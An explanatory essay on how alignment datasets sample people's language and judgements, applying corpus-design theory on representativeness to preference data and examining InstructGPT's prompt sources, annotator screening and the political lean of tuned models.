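# Whose language and values are represented in preference and safety datasets

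## Alignment datasets and the theory of representative sampling

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a large body of writing, much of it from the web, in a stage called pretraining. After pretraining, the model has learned grammar, facts and many styles, but it is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages do that. Developers therefore train it further on alignment datasets, which are smaller collections of text and judgements that show it how to answer.

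Alignment datasets hold three kinds of material: instructions with good replies, preference comparisons, and red-team prompts. A preference comparison records that a person or a program judged one reply to a prompt better than another. People write red-team prompts to provoke harmful output so that developers can measure the failure or train it away. An annotator is anyone who writes, ranks or rates replies for a dataset.

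Every alignment dataset is a sample of people's language and judgements, because nobody can collect every request people will make of a chatbot or the opinion of everyone it will affect. Whatever is peculiar to the people sampled can pass into the model. Linguists have worked on a closely related problem since the 1960s, which is how to decide when a corpus, a large collection of text, represents the language or part of a language it is meant to stand for. The most influential answer is Douglas Biber's article *Representativeness in Corpus Design* (1993). Its concepts apply to alignment data with few changes, once it is clear where in the training process the sampling happens.

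### The path of one prompt

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. One of the paper's illustrative prompts, which the researchers wrote to resemble real requests, is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." It is a useful example for following the procedure from start to finish.

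In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, an annotator writes a good reply to the prompt, and the developers train the model to make that reply more probable. Along with the five ideas, the model learns the annotator's spelling, degree of politeness and notion of a career, which may include having a line manager and a pension.

The second step needs judgements instead of demonstrations. The fine-tuned model produces several replies to the same prompt, and an annotator ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine replies at a time. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four replies yield 6 preference comparisons and nine yield 36. On these pairs the developers train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Write y⁺ for the reply the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the other. The training then minimises, over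 all pairs,

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The difference between the two scores is the log odds that an annotator will prefer the first reply. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 means about a 73% chance.

In the third step, reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. A penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version. This step uses no new human labels, so the annotators' judgements affect it only through the reward model.

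Many developers now also use, or use instead, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trick is algebraic. As *Value Drifts* (2025) sets out, the reward can be rewritten in terms of the language model itself:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a fixed earlier version, β is a constant, and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Substituting this expression into the loss above cancels Z(x), because both replies answer the same prompt. The resulting loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred reply, relative to the earlier version, by more than it raises that of the rejected reply. A DPO record therefore contains only a prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected reply.

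According to *WildTrace* (2026), current recipes typically combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning often uses a newer algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, which saves computation by dropping one of the auxiliary networks that PPO needs. This change does not determine whose judgements the reward reflects.

Developers can also turn red-team prompts into preference data. A red-teamer might change the career prompt into a request for five ways to ruin a colleague's reputation without being caught. If the model complies, the developers can count the failure, or they can pair the reply with a refusal, mark the refusal as preferred and train on the pair. The requests the model learns to refuse then depend on which harms the red-teamers thought of and which language they wrote in.

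People or texts are selected at four points along this path. The prompt source determines which requests the dataset contains. The choice of annotators determines who judges the replies, and the annotator is usually not the person who wrote the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the annotator may therefore read a prompt differently from what its writer meant. The candidate replies limit what any judgement can express, because the annotator can choose only among them. If all the replies to the career prompt recommend talking to one's manager and taking up a new hobby, an annotator who would first consult family or a priest has no way to record that.

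The fourth selection lies in the rule that combines judgements, which is easy to overlook because it is part of the loss function. The score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the reply, but not on who judged them. Suppose that 70% of the comparisons between two replies come from annotators who always prefer the brisk one, and 30% from annotators who always prefer the gentle one. The loss is smallest when the brisk reply scores higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and that difference applies to every user. The reward model therefore does not distinguish a divided population from a uniform one whose members each choose the brisk reply 70% of the time. The 70% is also just the share of comparisons that one kind of annotator happened to supply, and it need not match the share of any public that prefers brisk replies.

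Each of these selections can come from a different place and year, and a description such as "the model was trained on human preferences" would hide most of this. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training after pretraining, uses prompts for one stage from HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons that the AI company Anthropic released in 2022. It leaves out the human labels and uses an open reward model to score new replies. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), the preference pairs for writing tasks are the model's own replies, ranked by a reward model trained in-house. For safety, the developers tried refusals written by people, then settled on refusals the model wrote under instruction. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026), on an open model for European Portuguese, describes a mixture of 478,000 preference pairs. For 180,000 entries added to improve the model's Portuguese,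 a much smaller model, Qwen 3-0.6B, supplied the rejected replies. The safety material includes a set made for the Portuguese cultural context alongside sets made elsewhere.

The literature often does not specify whom preference data should represent. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of open preference datasets, gives "behavior that appeals to human preferences" as one goal of preference tuning but does not say which humans. The overview *Large Language Models* (2026) lists unrepresentative labelers and almost entirely English data among the limits of supervised instruction tuning, the early method. But calling labelers "unrepresentative" means little without specifying what they should have represented.

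### Populations, frames and strata

Biber defines a sample as representative to the extent that it captures "the full range of variability" in a population. Assessing a sample therefore requires defining the population first. For Biber, that definition must specify which texts belong to the population and what categories of text it contains. Lancaster University's textbook unit *Representativeness, balance and sampling* uses the same idea to distinguish a corpus, which is designed to represent a language or a variety of one, from an archive, which is merely a collection of texts.

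The target population is the full set that the sample should represent, and the sampling frame is the list or channel from which the compilers draw. For the Brown corpus, the target population was written English published in the United States in 1961, and the frame was a list of the books and periodicals held by the Brown University library and the Providence Athenaeum, both in Providence, Rhode Island. An American pamphlet from 1961 that neither library held was part of the population but could not be selected. The compilers of the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen (LOB) corpus, the British counterpart for the same year, used a national bibliography for books and a press directory for periodicals, so their frame was a good deal closer to the population. Both teams could at least specify their frame. No catalogue exists for speech, and according to the Lancaster unit, a frame can be notoriously hard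 to construct.

As with speech, a developer who wants to represent "what people ask a chatbot" usually has no list to sample from, only a channel such as the customers of one product, visitors to one website or workers on one labour platform. Zaghouani (2026) writes in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* that many collections of dialect text come from social media and may favour young people, urban people and certain topics. Without a record of where the texts came from, Zaghouani argues, the resource becomes a proxy for platform use and cannot be read as evidence about a dialect community.

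The simplest way to sample from the frame is to number all the units and draw at random, but this can miss rare categories. If 1% of requests to a chatbot are in Welsh, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none (0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times). Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the population in advance into strata, subgroups that are fairly uniform inside, and sampling each one separately. The Brown and LOB corpora used 15 categories, including news reportage, academic prose and several sorts of fiction. Biber observes that a stratified sample is never less representative than a simple random one. Stratifying fixes the number of texts from each stratum, which removes one source of error and adds none, provided that any estimate for the whole population gives each stratum its proper weight.

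Biber proposes finding the strata with situational parameters, which describe the circumstances in which someone produces a text. Compilers can apply these parameters before looking at the text's wording. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to the career prompt.

| Parameter | Distinctions | The career prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Primary channel | written, spoken, scripted speech | written |
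| Format | published, unpublished | unpublished |
| Setting | institutional, other public, private | probably private |
| Addressee | how many; present or absent; how interactive; how much shared knowledge | one program, which answers at once and knows nothing about the writer |
| Addressor | age, sex, occupation and other traits; an individual or an institution | an individual, traits unrecorded |
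| Factuality | factual, imaginative, or between | between |
| Purposes | to persuade, entertain, inform, instruct, explain, narrate, keep records, express feelings and others | to get advice |
| Topics | open-ended | work, motivation |

Most rows concern the situation, and a variety of language tied to a situation is a register, such as the legal letter, the sports commentary or the chat with a friend. The addressor's traits concern who is speaking, and a variety tied to a group of speakers is a dialect. A dataset can cover many dialects but few registers, or the reverse. If a firm recruited contractors in fifty countries and had them all write quiz questions, it would get many dialects in one register. The logs of a single American law office would hold letters, summaries, angry emails and lunch orders, which are many registers in one dialect. Counting only countries would make the first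 dataset look more representative than it is, and counting only tasks would do the same for the second. Northern Arizona University's *Capturing language, one conversation at a time* describes LANA-CASE, a new corpus of American conversation that aims to cover both the full range of speakers' regions, ages, genders and educational backgrounds and the purposes of conversation, from storytelling and joking to problem-solving and advice.

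The criteria in the table are all deliberately external to the text. According to the Lancaster unit, selecting texts by their linguistic features and then studying those features would be circular, because the design would have fixed the result. Builders of alignment datasets run the same risk when they keep only the annotators whose ratings match their own and then report high agreement. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the annotators are there to copy the designers' judgement, to inform it, or to decide on behalf of a population. Even with external criteria, the first design is not final. Biber recommends compiling a first version, analysing it, finding where the variation is greatest and revising the sample, then repeating the cycle.

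Compilers also choose whether to define the population by production (the people who speak and write), by reception (the people who hear and read) or as a set of products (the texts themselves, sorted by category). Brown and LOB are samples of products. The compilers of the British National Corpus (BNC), a collection of about 100 million words completed in 1994, considered production and reception. For informal speech, they chose 124 volunteers by age group, sex, social class and region, and had them record their conversations. For popular novels, they consulted best-seller lists and library circulation figures to include widely read books.

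With chatbots, the three definitions produce very different samples. A programmer may send a thousand requests in a week while a retired teacher sends one. The programmer would count a thousand times as much as the teacher in a sample of products, but the same in a sample of producers. A sample by reception would have to account for who reads the replies, including people who read an email that a chatbot drafted but never typed a prompt themselves.

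### Proportions in a corpus and in a survey

Biber argues that a corpus should not reproduce the proportions of the language it samples. Building a proportional corpus would mean following a cross-section of people and collecting whatever they say and write. He reasons that about 90% of the result would be conversation and perhaps 3% letters and notes. Newspapers, fiction, scholarship, lectures, broadcasts and everything else would make up the remainder, because very few people ever produce such texts. This corpus would be nearly useless to linguists, who want to know how language varies from one register to another and need enough texts from each. Frequency is also a bad guide to importance, since a law or a news broadcast reaches far more people than a remark over breakfast. The BNC, which many regard as a model of balance, is 90% writing and 10% speech, close to the reverse of Biber's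 proportional corpus.

Not everyone has followed Biber here. The Lancaster unit recommends making the number of samples in each category proportional to its frequency "and/or weights" in the population, but acknowledges that these proportions are hard to determine objectively. The phrase is compatible with both positions, since a weight can express importance as well as frequency. The unit also describes any claim that a corpus is balanced as largely an act of faith, because there is no reliable measure of balance.

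An opinion survey that estimates what share of adults favour a policy must count each adult equally. If pensioners make up a fifth of the public but half of the respondents, the raw percentage gives their views too much weight. Pollsters may interview extra members of a small group to study it, but they must weight those answers down before reporting a national figure.

An alignment dataset is both a collection of texts and a survey of opinion. Biber's argument applies to its prompts and replies, which are texts. A model that has to handle a tenancy dispute, a poem and a question in Sicilian needs examples of each, even if most real traffic consists of homework and code. The dataset's comparisons are opinions about which reply is better. If they are meant to represent a public, the proportions of different groups among the people who made them matter as they do in a poll.

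A linguist can study only the conversation in the British National Corpus and ignore the other nine-tenths. Training instead sums the loss over every record in the dataset, so the proportions act as weights whether or not anyone chose them. Adding extra red-team prompts for coverage, or extra comparisons from a minority for fairness, changes those weights. Deciding how large each stratum should be and how to weight it afterwards is therefore a separate problem from making sure it is included.

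### What size can repair

Samples vary by luck, and statistics gives the amount. Suppose a linguist counts some feature, such as nouns per thousand words, in n texts. Let s be the standard deviation, which measures how much the count differs from text to text. The standard error of the average is

s/√n.

The standard error, s/√n, indicates how far the sample's average is likely to fall from the population's. In Biber's example, the standard deviation s is 30, so the standard error is 30/3 = 10 with 9 texts and 30/6 = 5 with 36. Quadrupling the number of texts halves the error, and reducing it to 1 would take 900 texts. The formula also shows why no single sample size suits every purpose, since a rare or erratic feature needs more texts than one that hardly varies from text to text.

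The n in the formula counts independent units, so it can be small even when the total is large. Davies (2023), in a review of *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora*, gives an example from the academic part of the BNC, which has more than 15 million words. Its 35 most frequent noun pairs include "gall bladder" and "bile acid". Many of the medical terms in that list come from perhaps five to ten texts, so for this purpose the sample is only those few texts.

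Preference data has the same structure. When one person ranks nine replies to the career prompt, the dataset gains 36 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled such comparisons together as if they were separate observations, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from a prompt together fixed the overfitting, but the 36 comparisons are still evidence of only one person's view of one request.

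A bad frame does damage of another kind, which no number of observations will mend. Let c be the share of the population that the frame reaches, and let m_in and m_out be the averages among those inside and outside it. A perfectly random sample from the frame will miss the population's average by

(1 − c)(m_in − m_out),

and n appears nowhere in the expression. Take an invented case in which the frame reaches half of a chatbot's users. Inside it, 70% prefer the brisk reply to the career prompt. Outside it, 20% do. The true figure for all users is 45%, so most of them want the gentle reply. A sample of 100 from the frame will give about 70%, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. A sample of 10,000 will also give about 70%, with a standard error of 0.46. The larger sample yields a more exact estimate of the wrong quantity, and a reward model trained on it will favour, with greater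 confidence, the reply that the majority dislikes.

By the same formula, a narrow frame is harmless if people inside and outside it would answer alike, because m_in then equals m_out and the error is zero. That may well hold for whether a sum is correct or a summary leaves out the main point, but it is much less likely for tone or for what counts as an insult. A builder can learn which case applies only by asking at least a few of the people the frame leaves out.

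In *Exploring Methods for Evaluating Corpus Representativeness*, the linguists Gray, Egbert and Biber object that some corpus builders treat size as the most important part of design. The Lancaster unit calls it arguably unwarranted to assume that a corpus will balance itself once it is big enough. To separate the effect of size from that of sampling method, Gray and colleagues designed a test on a population that is known in full, the roughly 5.3 million articles of Wikipedia. The test uses four sampling methods at four sizes, from about 53 articles to about 53,000, and compares each sample with the whole. Companies that run chatbots have the same unusual advantage with their own users' prompts, because they hold the complete log, but outsiders who work from a released sample do not.

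### The revision of 2022 and what compilers report

Biber has since revised the theory with Jesse Egbert and Bethany Gray. Gray and colleagues had already distinguished two kinds of representativeness. A corpus represents its target domain if it contains the range of text types found there, and it is linguistically representative if it contains the range of distributions of the linguistic features under study. Linguistic representativeness depends on the feature, so the same corpus can be adequate for studying a common grammatical structure and inadequate for studying vocabulary.

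Egbert, Biber and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Corpus Design and Representativeness in Practice* that a corpus is representative only with respect to a research goal. In their procedure, compilers start with the research question. They then describe the domain, which is the population of texts they care about, and define an operational domain, which is the part they can reach and sample. They evaluate the operational domain against the full domain, and later the corpus against the operational domain. After that, they determine how many texts the chosen linguistic variable requires. Finally, they document every step. The full book, *Designing and Evaluating Language Corpora* (2022), describes representativeness as resting on the "dual pillars" of domain considerations (which texts belong) and distribution considerations (how many are enough).

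The improvement over the 1993 version is that the loss between the population and the sampling frame becomes something to examine and report. For alignment data, it matters at least as much that representativeness depends on the goal. The same comparisons might be a fair guide to whether people like numbered lists but no guide to how they want a chatbot to discuss a death in the family. A builder who reuses a dataset for a new purpose therefore has to show that it is representative for that purpose.

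Davies, who built the Corpus of Contemporary American English (COCA), contests much of the book. Egbert, Biber and Gray had criticized COCA for lacking emails, text messages and workplace talk, and for consisting almost entirely of edited writing or scripted speech by professionals. Davies replies that he never claimed COCA represents all of American English, and that its speech is unscripted, though it comes from national television and radio. He also asks where the demand for coverage would end, since people read more billboards and restaurant menus in a month than poems, yet nobody faults a general corpus for having no menus. This is a difficulty for the theory, because a list of situations gives no rule for how finely to divide them. But it weakens the case for seeking a complete corpus more than the case for requiring compilers to name a population, because a corpus described as edited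 prose and broadcast talk does not need to include menus.

The two sides also disagree about evidence. The book surveys thirty corpora and reports no known empirical evaluation of any of them for representativeness. Davies finds this baffling. His web corpus covers twenty English-speaking countries, and he counts it as validation if words thought to be typical of Ireland, such as "banjaxed", are more common in the Irish portion and other studies of Irish English agree. Such checks provide some validation, and builders of preference datasets could use more of them. But they test a corpus only where somebody already knows the answer, and corpora built from similar sampling frames can agree because they share the same gap.

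The findings on documentation are less open to dispute. In *Recent trends in corpus design and reporting*, Hashimoto and Nelson examined 709 uses of corpora in 370 articles from three specialist journals, published between 2010 and 2019. The articles gave no sampling method for 409 of these uses (58%) and no description of the population for 103, although the coders accepted even vague descriptions. Among the uses with a stated method, 98 had stratified samples, 87 had convenience samples (whatever was easiest to obtain), and only 25 had random samples. Corpus specialists published these articles nearly two decades or more after Biber's paper.

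About 70% of the corpora reused from earlier studies appeared without any pointer to fuller documentation. The BNC alone accounted for at least 67 of the 709, and Hashimoto and Nelson note that each reuse magnifies any skew in the original, until it is unclear whether researchers are learning about British English or about the BNC. Public preference datasets are reused in the same way, as the HH-RLHF prompts were in Rufus-Air, and their skews carry over into models whose users have never heard of the source.

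### Questions to put to a dataset

The theory of corpus design thus provides questions to ask about any alignment dataset, and a builder who has followed it should be able to answer them all.

1. Which requests, and which people, is the dataset meant to stand for, and for what purpose?
2. Who wrote the prompts, and through what channel did those prompts arrive?
3. Who judged the replies, from what frame did the builders recruit them, and were they there to copy the designers' judgement, inform it or decide for others?
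4. Which replies could the annotators choose among, and what produced those replies?
5. What rule turned the judgements into a training signal, and how much did each contributor's judgement count in it?

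## InstructGPT: forty contractors and the customers of one company

OpenAI gave customers a first version of InstructGPT in early 2021. Although current models are far more capable, it is still worth studying because few later developers have published as much about where their training data came from. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) describe reward models as part of the process that encodes values into a system, and say that developers had historically neither released them nor evaluated them rigorously. Ouyang and colleagues at least documented what went into InstructGPT's reward model, including the source of the prompts, the hiring test for annotators and some of the annotators' backgrounds.

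### Prompts from the Playground

The main source of prompts was OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which customers use to send text to its models and build products on them. Ouyang and colleagues took prompts only from the Playground, a web page where customers try the models by hand, because OpenAI could notify users there that it might train on their prompts. They excluded traffic from finished products, so the sample could include a programmer testing a chatbot in the Playground but not a shopper who typed a complaint into the finished chatbot.

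For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this tilted the customer pool towards the company's networks. The researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and kept at most about 200 from each customer. The cap makes the dataset somewhat more like a sample of customers, because a programmer who sends a thousand requests contributes no more than about 200. The reward model's training data held an average of 5.35 prompts per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers.

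Customers could not supply the first prompts. GPT-3 continued text instead of following instructions, so its users rarely wrote any. OpenAI therefore had annotators invent tasks, write instructions with several worked examples, and write prompts for uses that people had described in waitlist applications. The share of annotator-written prompts varies greatly between the three training steps.

| Training step | Prompts written by annotators | Prompts from customers |
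|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Annotators wrote 89% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, so the model first learned to follow instructions mostly from requests invented for training. The count of 11,295 annotator-written prompts also overstates their variety, because the researchers built several prompts from one instruction by changing its worked examples. In the later training steps, most prompts came from customers.

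Annotators sorted the reward model's customer prompts into ten uses. Requests to generate text, such as an advertisement or a short story, made up 45.6%. Open questions made up 12.4%, brainstorming (which includes the career prompt) 11.2%, chat 8.4% and rewriting 6.6%. The remaining 16% were summaries, classification and a few smaller uses. Builders of academic test sets at the time favoured tasks that a program could score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for.

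Requests for a moral judgement made up only about 1.1% of the reward model's training prompts and 0.3% of those for supervised fine-tuning. These shares may accurately reflect what people wanted from the Playground, but they left the reward model with perhaps a few hundred moral questions to learn from. Stratified sampling would have let the researchers choose that number.

An automatic classifier labeled 96% of the prompts as English, but Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99% or higher because the classifier made mistakes. The rest included at least 20 languages, among them Swahili, Malayalam and Tibetan. The researchers generally told annotators to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to judge, though some annotators used a translation service for simple ones. InstructGPT could still follow instructions in other languages, but it often replied in English.

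### How OpenAI chose its annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. OpenAI kept the team small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with people who did the work full time. The researchers used four criteria to select the contractors.

1. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could arouse strong negative feelings, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
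2. Candidates ranked several replies to customers' prompts, and the researchers measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. Candidates wrote replies to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers graded them from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

The researchers applied soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a grade of 6 on the written replies. They could not legally hire by demographic group, so they used the self-assessment to choose a team that could recognise offensive material in many settings. The self-assessment was the only criterion that did not measure candidates against the researchers' own judgement.

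The emphasis on agreement came from an earlier project on summarising Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) designed the project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, in response to a previous attempt in which annotators had rewarded summaries that the researchers considered poor. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments" and hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. They trained the annotators, held office hours, monitored agreement and dismissed the lowest performers.

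On one set of comparisons, the annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the annotators were about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to each other. When researchers discussed the comparisons among themselves, their agreement reached about 95%. The standard that annotators had to match was thus partly formed through discussion during the project.

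For InstructGPT, 19 annotators answered a voluntary survey about themselves. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, with one person each from seven other countries. These percentages fit 18 answers, so 22% means four people and 17% means three. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Seventeen of the 19 had a university degree. The published results do not cover income, religion or politics, or show how many comparisons each person made.

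The mix of nationalities depended on who was available through the two vendors, passed the test and answered the survey, and was not a target. In a survey of 21 respondents that Stiennon and colleagues ran two years earlier, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. "Human feedback" at the same company could therefore come from noticeably different groups from one project to the next.

### One judgement per comparison

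To save money, OpenAI had a single annotator judge most comparisons. Where it could compare annotators on the training team, they agreed 72.6% of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time if every comparison had a winner.

The same agreement rate can arise in very different ways. Let p be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular of two replies. Two annotators picked at random then agree with probability

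p² + (1 − p)².

If the majority were the same size on every comparison, an agreement rate of 72.6% would require about 84% of annotators to prefer the same response each time. But the rate would be about the same if annotators were unanimous on 45% of the comparisons and evenly split on the other 55%, because 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.5 is about 0.73. More than half of the labels would then depend only on who happened to get the task. With one label per comparison, nobody can tell from the dataset which labels are contested.

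Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the most common answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per comparison, to get through more comparisons. That is reasonable if disagreement is just noise around a correct answer, since noise averages out over many labels. But if annotators disagree because they want different things, averaging hides the minority's view. Ouyang and colleagues recognise this and suggest that, for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, it may be better to give more weight to annotators from that group.

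### Testing the model on other annotators

Ouyang and colleagues report that their models generalise to the preferences of annotators who produced no training data. Their two tests of this support somewhat different conclusions.

In one test, the researchers divided the screened team into five groups, trained a reward model on the judgements of four groups and had it predict the choices of the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of people left out of their training data and 72.4% of the choices of people included in it. Annotators agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time, so even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would be right between 73% and 84% of the time. The gap between the two scores is small, so the reward models had mostly learned preferences that the team shared rather than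 individual quirks.

For the other test, OpenAI hired new annotators from the same vendors without screening them. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training team did, which is evidence that the result did not depend on the screening. They also agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more often than the training team did, but they may have judged easier comparisons.

Both tests measure variation only among people within the sampling frame. They provide no estimate for people whom Upwork and Scale AI would never have supplied, such as a retired farmer or anyone who does not read English. If annotators from the two vendors share a taste for cheerful, tidy lists, leaving out some annotators will not reveal it.

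The questions were also not very divisive. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, and people with very different values can agree that an answer is better than none. The overall accuracy is almost no evidence of how well the reward model predicts choices on contested questions. If it did no better than a coin flip on moral questions, which are about 1% of prompts, its overall accuracy would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point, well within the reported margin of error of 0.9. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment with new annotators preliminary and ask for more work on broader groups and on prompts that people disagree about.

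### Copying, informing or deciding

The paper includes a section on whom OpenAI was aligning the model to. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the annotators influenced the model through their preferences, which reflected their instructions and the fact that they were paid. The researchers influenced it by writing those instructions and answering questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers influenced it through their prompts, and what customers want may differ from what is good for the people who use their products. The researchers describe their annotators as "clearly not representative" of everyone who will use the model or be affected by it. They claim only to have shown that the method can align a model with a particular reference group for a particular application.

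The researchers suspect that their own instructions to annotators caused one of InstructGPT's faults. They had told annotators to reward replies that admitted uncertainty, and the model hedged on simple questions. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately.

Whether an unrepresentative team is a fault depends on what its members were there to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train InstructGPT. Suppose an annotator has to judge whether a joke about a religion is offensive. In the extension role, she should answer as the designers would, and they may overrule her whenever they disagree. In the evidence role, she reports something the designers may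 not know, such as how believers take such jokes, and it would be irrational for them to ignore her. In the authority role, her answer counts because she belongs to a group that represents the public, and the designers have agreed to follow that group's decisions even when they disagree.

Annotators don't have authority just because they were hired to annotate. Coyne argues that, for a group to have authority, it must be a random or representative selection of the population, and the designers must consent to its power. Different roles also call for different designs, as do evidence about facts and evidence about a community's views.

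| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people who reproduce the designers' judgements | Which reply best fits company policy? | against the designers' own labels, or against one another | one verdict; disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about facts | people with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | against one another | one verdict is usually enough |
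| Evidence about a community's views | a representative group, or good judges of the community | Would most people find this offensive? | neither method, since members of a community differ | keep the share of votes on each side |
| Authority | a random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this? | neither method, since the group sets the standard | a question of fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

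Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and the screening largely supports this. Comparing candidates' flags and rankings with the researchers' own is a sensible way to find people who will copy the researchers, but it reveals little about what anyone else thinks. Coyne also finds that parts of the design work against each other, which he calls self-defeat. His example is OpenAI's attention to sensitive speech, including the question about cultural groups, which suggests that the company wanted knowledge its researchers lacked.

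Coyne allows that designers may want their annotators to track somebody else's standard, such as a community's sense of what is offensive. Ouyang and colleagues did aim for annotators who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups, so on a more charitable reading, the question about cultural groups could serve that aim. The flagging test would still be a problem, because a candidate who correctly recognised an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for it.

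The instructions were mixed as well. Coyne points out that annotators who are told replies should be "helpful, truthful, and harmless" cannot tell whether to apply the company's standard, their community's or their own. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, annotators were asked which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is a question about their own preference and does not fit extension.

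If the role is extension, Coyne considers complaints about representativeness "simply misplaced". The annotators are then not a sample of the public, and it matters that four of them were Bangladeshi and none was over 65 only if this made them worse at copying the researchers' judgments. This seems right in principle, but the copying was far from exact. With a cutoff of 75%, an annotator could disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the test items and still pass. Random disagreements would mostly cancel out, but any that came from shared habits, such as a common idea of politeness, would pass into the reward model without anyone having chosen them. The makeup of the team therefore matters somewhat even under extension.

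Extension also has to be the right role for the question. Coyne thinks it suits matters of style, in which a company has a legitimate interest. He recommends evidence for factual accuracy, and authority for political controversies because the public has a stake in the answer. OpenAI used the same team and procedure for both style and political controversies. By Coyne's standard, its screening was defensible for the advertisements and short stories that made up much of its data, but it would be a poor basis for deciding how a widely used model should discuss abortion.

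### From the annotators' opinions to the model's

A skewed group of annotators is a concern mainly if the skew reaches the model. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by putting 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans to nine models from two developers, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Pew had already asked thousands of people the same questions, so the researchers could compare each model with 60 demographic groups. They recorded the probability a model gave to each answer and treated those probabilities like the percentages in a poll, without assuming that the model holds opinions.

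Their score takes account of the order of the answers. On a question with N answers, let W be the average number of steps along the scale by which one must shift one set of responses to turn it into the other, using the shortest route. The agreement on that question is

1 − W/(N − 1),

and the final score is the average over all questions. Suppose a question has four answers from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group chooses "a great deal". A model that always chooses the next answer, "a fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always chooses "not at all" scores 0.

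The base models, which had only been pretrained, agreed most with people who had low incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's tuned models leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. The table compares the base model davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI tuned with human feedback.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
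| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |

The tuned model was further from all four groups than the base model was, and its lean means only that it was closer to some of them than to others. Santurkar and colleagues attribute much of this distance to the model's certainty. On most questions it put more than 99% of the probability on one answer, so it resembled the most common liberal opinion more than the range of opinions that real liberals hold.

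Santurkar and colleagues observe that the favoured groups resemble the annotators in the InstructGPT survey, most of whom were young and had degrees. The survey included no one over 65, a group that all the models represented poorly. This match is only weak evidence, because the survey results don't cover income, religion or politics, and only three respondents were American, so most of the annotators belong to none of the groups in an American poll. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that they cannot conclude that their method recovers the annotators' opinions, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the annotators behind its commercial models.

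If the screening worked as intended, the annotators were copying the researchers, so the lean could also come from the researchers' instructions. Tuning does not always produce such a shift, since AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models.

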